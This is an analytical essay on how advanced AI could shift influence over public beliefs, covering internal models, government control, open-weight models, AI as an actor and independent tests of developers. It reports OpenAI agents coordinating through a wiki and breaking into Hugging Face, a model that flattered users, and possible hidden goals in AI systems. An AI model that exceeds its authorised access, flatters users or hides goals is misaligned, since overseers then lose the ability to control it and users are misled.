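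Rivalry can expose errors that these trades would otherwise hide. Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about the weakness in Fable 5, and Anthropic's chief science officer explained what was wrong with OpenAI's preferred measure of capability. Both companies had commercial interests, but their information was no less useful. But rivals can only expose errors they can see. A newspaper's competitors can publicly correct a misleading article, whereas chatbot conversations are private, so nobody else sees most of the answers. Rivalry also exposes little when competitors agree on what to withhold, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries.

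### If a few developers pull ahead

Companies already keep some of their best models to themselves. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had an internal model that performed better than Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). In November, more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). If they are right, withholding the models is sensible, but it also means developers know more and more about advanced AI that nobody else can check.

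An unreleased model has no public audience, but it can still affect what people believe because companies use internal models to develop public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of external use for this reason. If an internal model with a slight slant helped to choose training data, that slant could reach a billion people through a chatbot. A company could also use its best model to predict how legislators will respond to a bill, or to write a case for its preferred policy that officials could not match. Outsiders never see these internal models, so they cannot offer the kind of public criticism that often leads companies to improve released products.

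The executives who decide what the internal model does would gain the most influence, along with any officials and evaluators they brief. Academics would lose influence because they would be studying models that the leading companies had already stopped using. Smaller developers and governments without early access would also lose influence.

This course assumes that the lead lasts. Rivals might catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or stealing the model. The leader also has to pay for its computers, which gives it a reason to sell access to its best work. Regulators could intervene too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says regulators should ask for information on a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards and who oversees it. Developers could put some of this in public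 documents and some in the private reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU call for. But private reports would mostly help regulators, and the rules have gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear, so a company might use a model for everyday operations and still call it research.

### If governments take close control of developers

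*The Cairo Review* predicts that the US government will tighten its control of AI in stages. Officials would first ask for information, such as test results and details of large computing clusters, and then set conditions on who may use a model. Later, the most sensitive models would run in secure facilities, and the government would get priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalisation would come only if these measures failed, or after a crisis. Events that could speed this up include a model with obviously dangerous abilities, a big training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

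The de facto licensing of American models is an early sign. *The Cairo Review* also mentions President Trump's interest in the government owning shares in leading developers, and a draft Senate bill that refers to "potential nationalization". Its June article predicted that the dispute over Fable 5 would strengthen the case for a formal review process with clear authority. The testing framework was still unpublished in November, so government control has so far grown faster than accountability.

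Security agencies and the president's staff would gain the most influence. Cloud companies might also gain some, because they host the models and can report misuse. Developers' leaders would find it harder to refuse a government request. Independent experts and opposition parties would lose influence if the government classified the evidence they needed. Government controls have mostly concerned security so far, but if officials used them to demand changes to models' answers on political questions, their successors would inherit the same power.

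This course depends on a government being able to control a developer without driving away the engineers who make it valuable. It becomes more likely if the United States and China misread each other. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security. American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised. Both readings are incomplete, according to *The Cairo Review*, but either could lead a government to tighten control over its own developers.

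### If capable open-weight models spread widely

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models, an early sign that advanced AI might end up outside anyone's control. In that case, any government, party or university with enough computing power could run a capable model and change how it behaves. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that this was never possible with social media, because nobody could run their own copy of a large platform. One capable institution could adapt a model for all the countries that share a language or belong to the same alliance, so not every country would need its own experts.

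Medium-sized countries would gain influence over the answers their citizens get, and researchers could study a model without asking its developer. Propagandists would gain too, because they could remove a model's safeguards and retrain it to persuade people. The largest American developers would have less discretion, because dissatisfied customers could leave more easily. Export controls would also matter less. China's government might gain some influence abroad, since restrictions in Chinese models can survive retraining.

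But most people will not run their own model. The Ohio voter will probably use whatever her phone or search engine offers, so open-weight models may mainly transfer influence from developers to the companies that choose these defaults. Institutions also tend to prefer a finished product with documentation, support and a contract. A group of countries that wanted its own model would have to agree on whose values the model should follow, and would still depend on a few chip suppliers. This scenario also assumes that developers keep publishing strong models. If unreleased models pulled far ahead, people who relied on open-weight models would be more independent but would get worse advice.

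### How one course could lead to another

These courses could easily happen together. If the US government can withdraw an American model at short notice, foreign companies have a reason to choose a model that nobody can take away. *The Cairo Review* predicts that American controls will make Chinese open-weight models more popular for this reason. Similarly, reports that companies are hiding dangerous models could push a government to take control of them.

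Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many predictions about AI leave out how people will react. He includes *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems took over more decisions. In a mild version, people would stay wealthy through investments or government payments, but markets would respond less and less to what they wanted. Jedlička objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People organise against changes they dislike, and they can do so before a technology arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause serious conflict even if no one builds it.

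This is a good reason to doubt that any one course will continue unchanged. It helps less in judging which course will prevail, because Jedlička does not estimate how strong the reactions would be. People also have to notice a problem before they can organise against it, and they may not notice a gradual loss of influence over their own beliefs. The most likely outcome for the next few years seems to be a mixture in which a few American companies hold the best models under informal government control, while much of the world increasingly uses open-weight ones.

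### Who could build the best tools for reasoning or distortion?

Today, a good AI fact-checker or forecasting system requires skilled people as well as a good model. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that many useful tools are already possible but nobody has put in the work to build them. Once AI does most research and development, an organisation with enough computing power could get that work done quickly. The organisations with the most computing power could then build the best tools for reasoning, or for distorting what other people believe. Responsible organisations currently tend to have more of the editorial judgement and expertise needed to track misinformation. Forethought expects automation to reduce this advantage, because irresponsible organisations can buy computing power too.

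Besides computing power, a builder needs a way to tell whether a tool is right. Builders can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, so forecasting tools should improve quickly. They have no similar way to score answers about whether a digital mind is conscious, and a tool trained to give answers that people find helpful might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. People also have to trust a tool enough to use it, and an early favourite could keep its users by recommending itself over better rivals. An organisation with the best tools could use what it learned to make money or win political fights, then put the gains towards staying ahead.

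The argument seems sound about building tools, especially since AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. It is less certain that people would adopt them, though many Americans use chatbots despite low trust in AI companies.

In its earlier essay on epistemics, Forethought doubts whether organisations that distorted everyone else's beliefs would still see clearly themselves. Companies and governments with a lot of computing power might find it easy to distract the public and outmanoeuvre critics, but their own AI systems would learn from the same distorted information. Elites might instead keep an accurate picture for themselves, and Forethought does not know which outcome is more likely.

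Waight and colleagues found that text scripted by the Chinese state had spread far beyond government websites, which makes the first possibility more believable. A careful government could keep a clean archive for its own models and check their forecasts against events. It would then probably stay well informed about prices, battles and harvests. It would have more trouble with questions where it gets little honest feedback, such as whether its citizens really support it or whether its AI systems have hidden goals. Mistakes about hidden goals might also be the hardest to reverse.

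### When is an AI system an actor in its own right?

An AI system can influence beliefs in ways that nobody chose, through its errors or values it picked up in training. This will matter more as AI systems do more without supervision. Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without sustained human input and actively shapes what others can know. They expect such agents to work as scientists, journalists, forecasters and archivists. For example, an AI archivist that reorganised a digital library would affect what later generations could find.

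*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems should already count as actors alongside people, states and businesses. A system qualifies if others have to plan around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass it. For example, a fraud detection system qualifies if a bank freezes every account the system flags. The system does not have to be conscious, and the paper notes that the law treats corporations as actors for similarly practical reasons. Markets do not qualify, because no identifiable part of a market makes decisions.

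The case against treating AI as an actor is that it credits a technology with what people do. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* calls it a "category error" to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making, and adds that people have long talked about markets and nations as if they had minds. If this is right, we should ask which people and companies can shape the technology to suit themselves.

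The two sides are closer than they sound, because both compare AI to organisations, and it makes sense to say that a ministry has influence even though it has no mind. They mainly disagree about whether an AI system's influence can be traced back to particular people. Tracing it has become harder since 2025, when Farrell and colleagues thought AI was very far from being able to act on a changing world and set itself new goals. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki to coordinate with each other and broke into Hugging Face. These incidents show that an AI system can do consequential things its developer did not intend, though not that the agents had opinions they wanted to spread.

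When comparing influence, it seems reasonable to attribute an AI system's effects to its developer as long as the developer can find and correct them. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. An AI system should count as a separate actor if nobody can tell that it is misleading people, or if nobody can realistically stop using it.

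This could happen first with advice to officials. Suppose each of 300 officials has a 20% chance of misjudging whether a model is dangerous. If their errors were independent, a majority would almost never be wrong. If they all followed one AI adviser that was wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time, even though each official would be right more often than before. Real officials already share briefings and assumptions, so the difference would be smaller, but they would still have good reason to consult several advisers that tend to make different mistakes.

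### Which checks could work, and who would have to agree?

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought suggests several ways for companies, governments and the public to check one another. All of them are easier to carry out if the organisations being checked cooperate.

| Check | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|
| Access to good AI advice at about the same time for companies, governments and opposition parties | The developer, the government and the parties, which would probably have to accept security rules |
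| Verification by institutions of different political affiliation | The developer and the institutions, plus the government if the system is classified |
| Published behaviour policies | The developer, plus the government for versions it uses in secret |
| Independent tests of truthfulness | For public models, only the testers, within the developer's terms of use; for unreleased models, the developer |

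A legislature could require developers to cooperate, though courts might strike down some of these requirements.

Simultaneous access is probably the hardest to arrange, because a governing party would have to let its opponents have a powerful tool. It might agree if it expected to lose the next election. The idea does not apply in a one-party state. Developers will always have their models first, so the most one can ask is that others get access before a developer uses a model for lobbying or political strategy. If computing power matters as much as Forethought thinks, an opposition party would also need a share of it, since access alone would leave the party far behind a government with its own data centres.

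Institutions with different political affiliations could inspect the same AI system, or each could train its own truth-seeking system and see whether the answers agree. Inspection seems the better option, because separately trained systems often share the same mistakes. The Ohio voter would have more reason to believe an answer about tariffs if an institution close to trade unions and another close to importers had both checked the system that produced it. The institutions would need technical staff. A partisan institution might reject any result it disliked, but it would at least have to explain why in public.

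Publishing a behaviour policy requires the least of developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. The main weakness is that a public policy may not cover internal models or versions built for a government. Developers should publish policies for those too, with redactions where security requires them. Developers could also give up some control over what goes into the policies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted a model's constitution. The resulting models were about as safe as those that followed a developer's constitution, and less biased. Different countries could reasonably choose different rules.

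Independent tests can show whether a model follows its policy. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "flip tests", which change who is associated with a position and keep everything else the same. If ChatGPT judged a safety failure more leniently when OpenAI was responsible than when Google was, that would suggest a bias towards its maker. Other tests would measure whether a model flatters users or is overconfident. Finnveden suggests checking whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a subject after discussing related topics with an AI system. This could reveal a model that misleads people by presenting true facts selectively, which ordinary fact-checking would miss.

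Such tests cost much less than building a competing model, so universities and charities could run them. Developers might train their models to pass, so Forethought recommends varying the methods. Most users would never read the results, but journalists and government buyers might. Turning the tests into law is riskier. Finnveden sees some value in a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI systems, but warns that it could be used to push political agendas if the courts or regulators judged falsehood unfairly.

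Researchers can test public models now and need almost no one's permission to do so. For unreleased models, a legislature could start by requiring developers to give access to evaluators from more than one political camp and to show any redacted evidence to a committee that includes opposition members.
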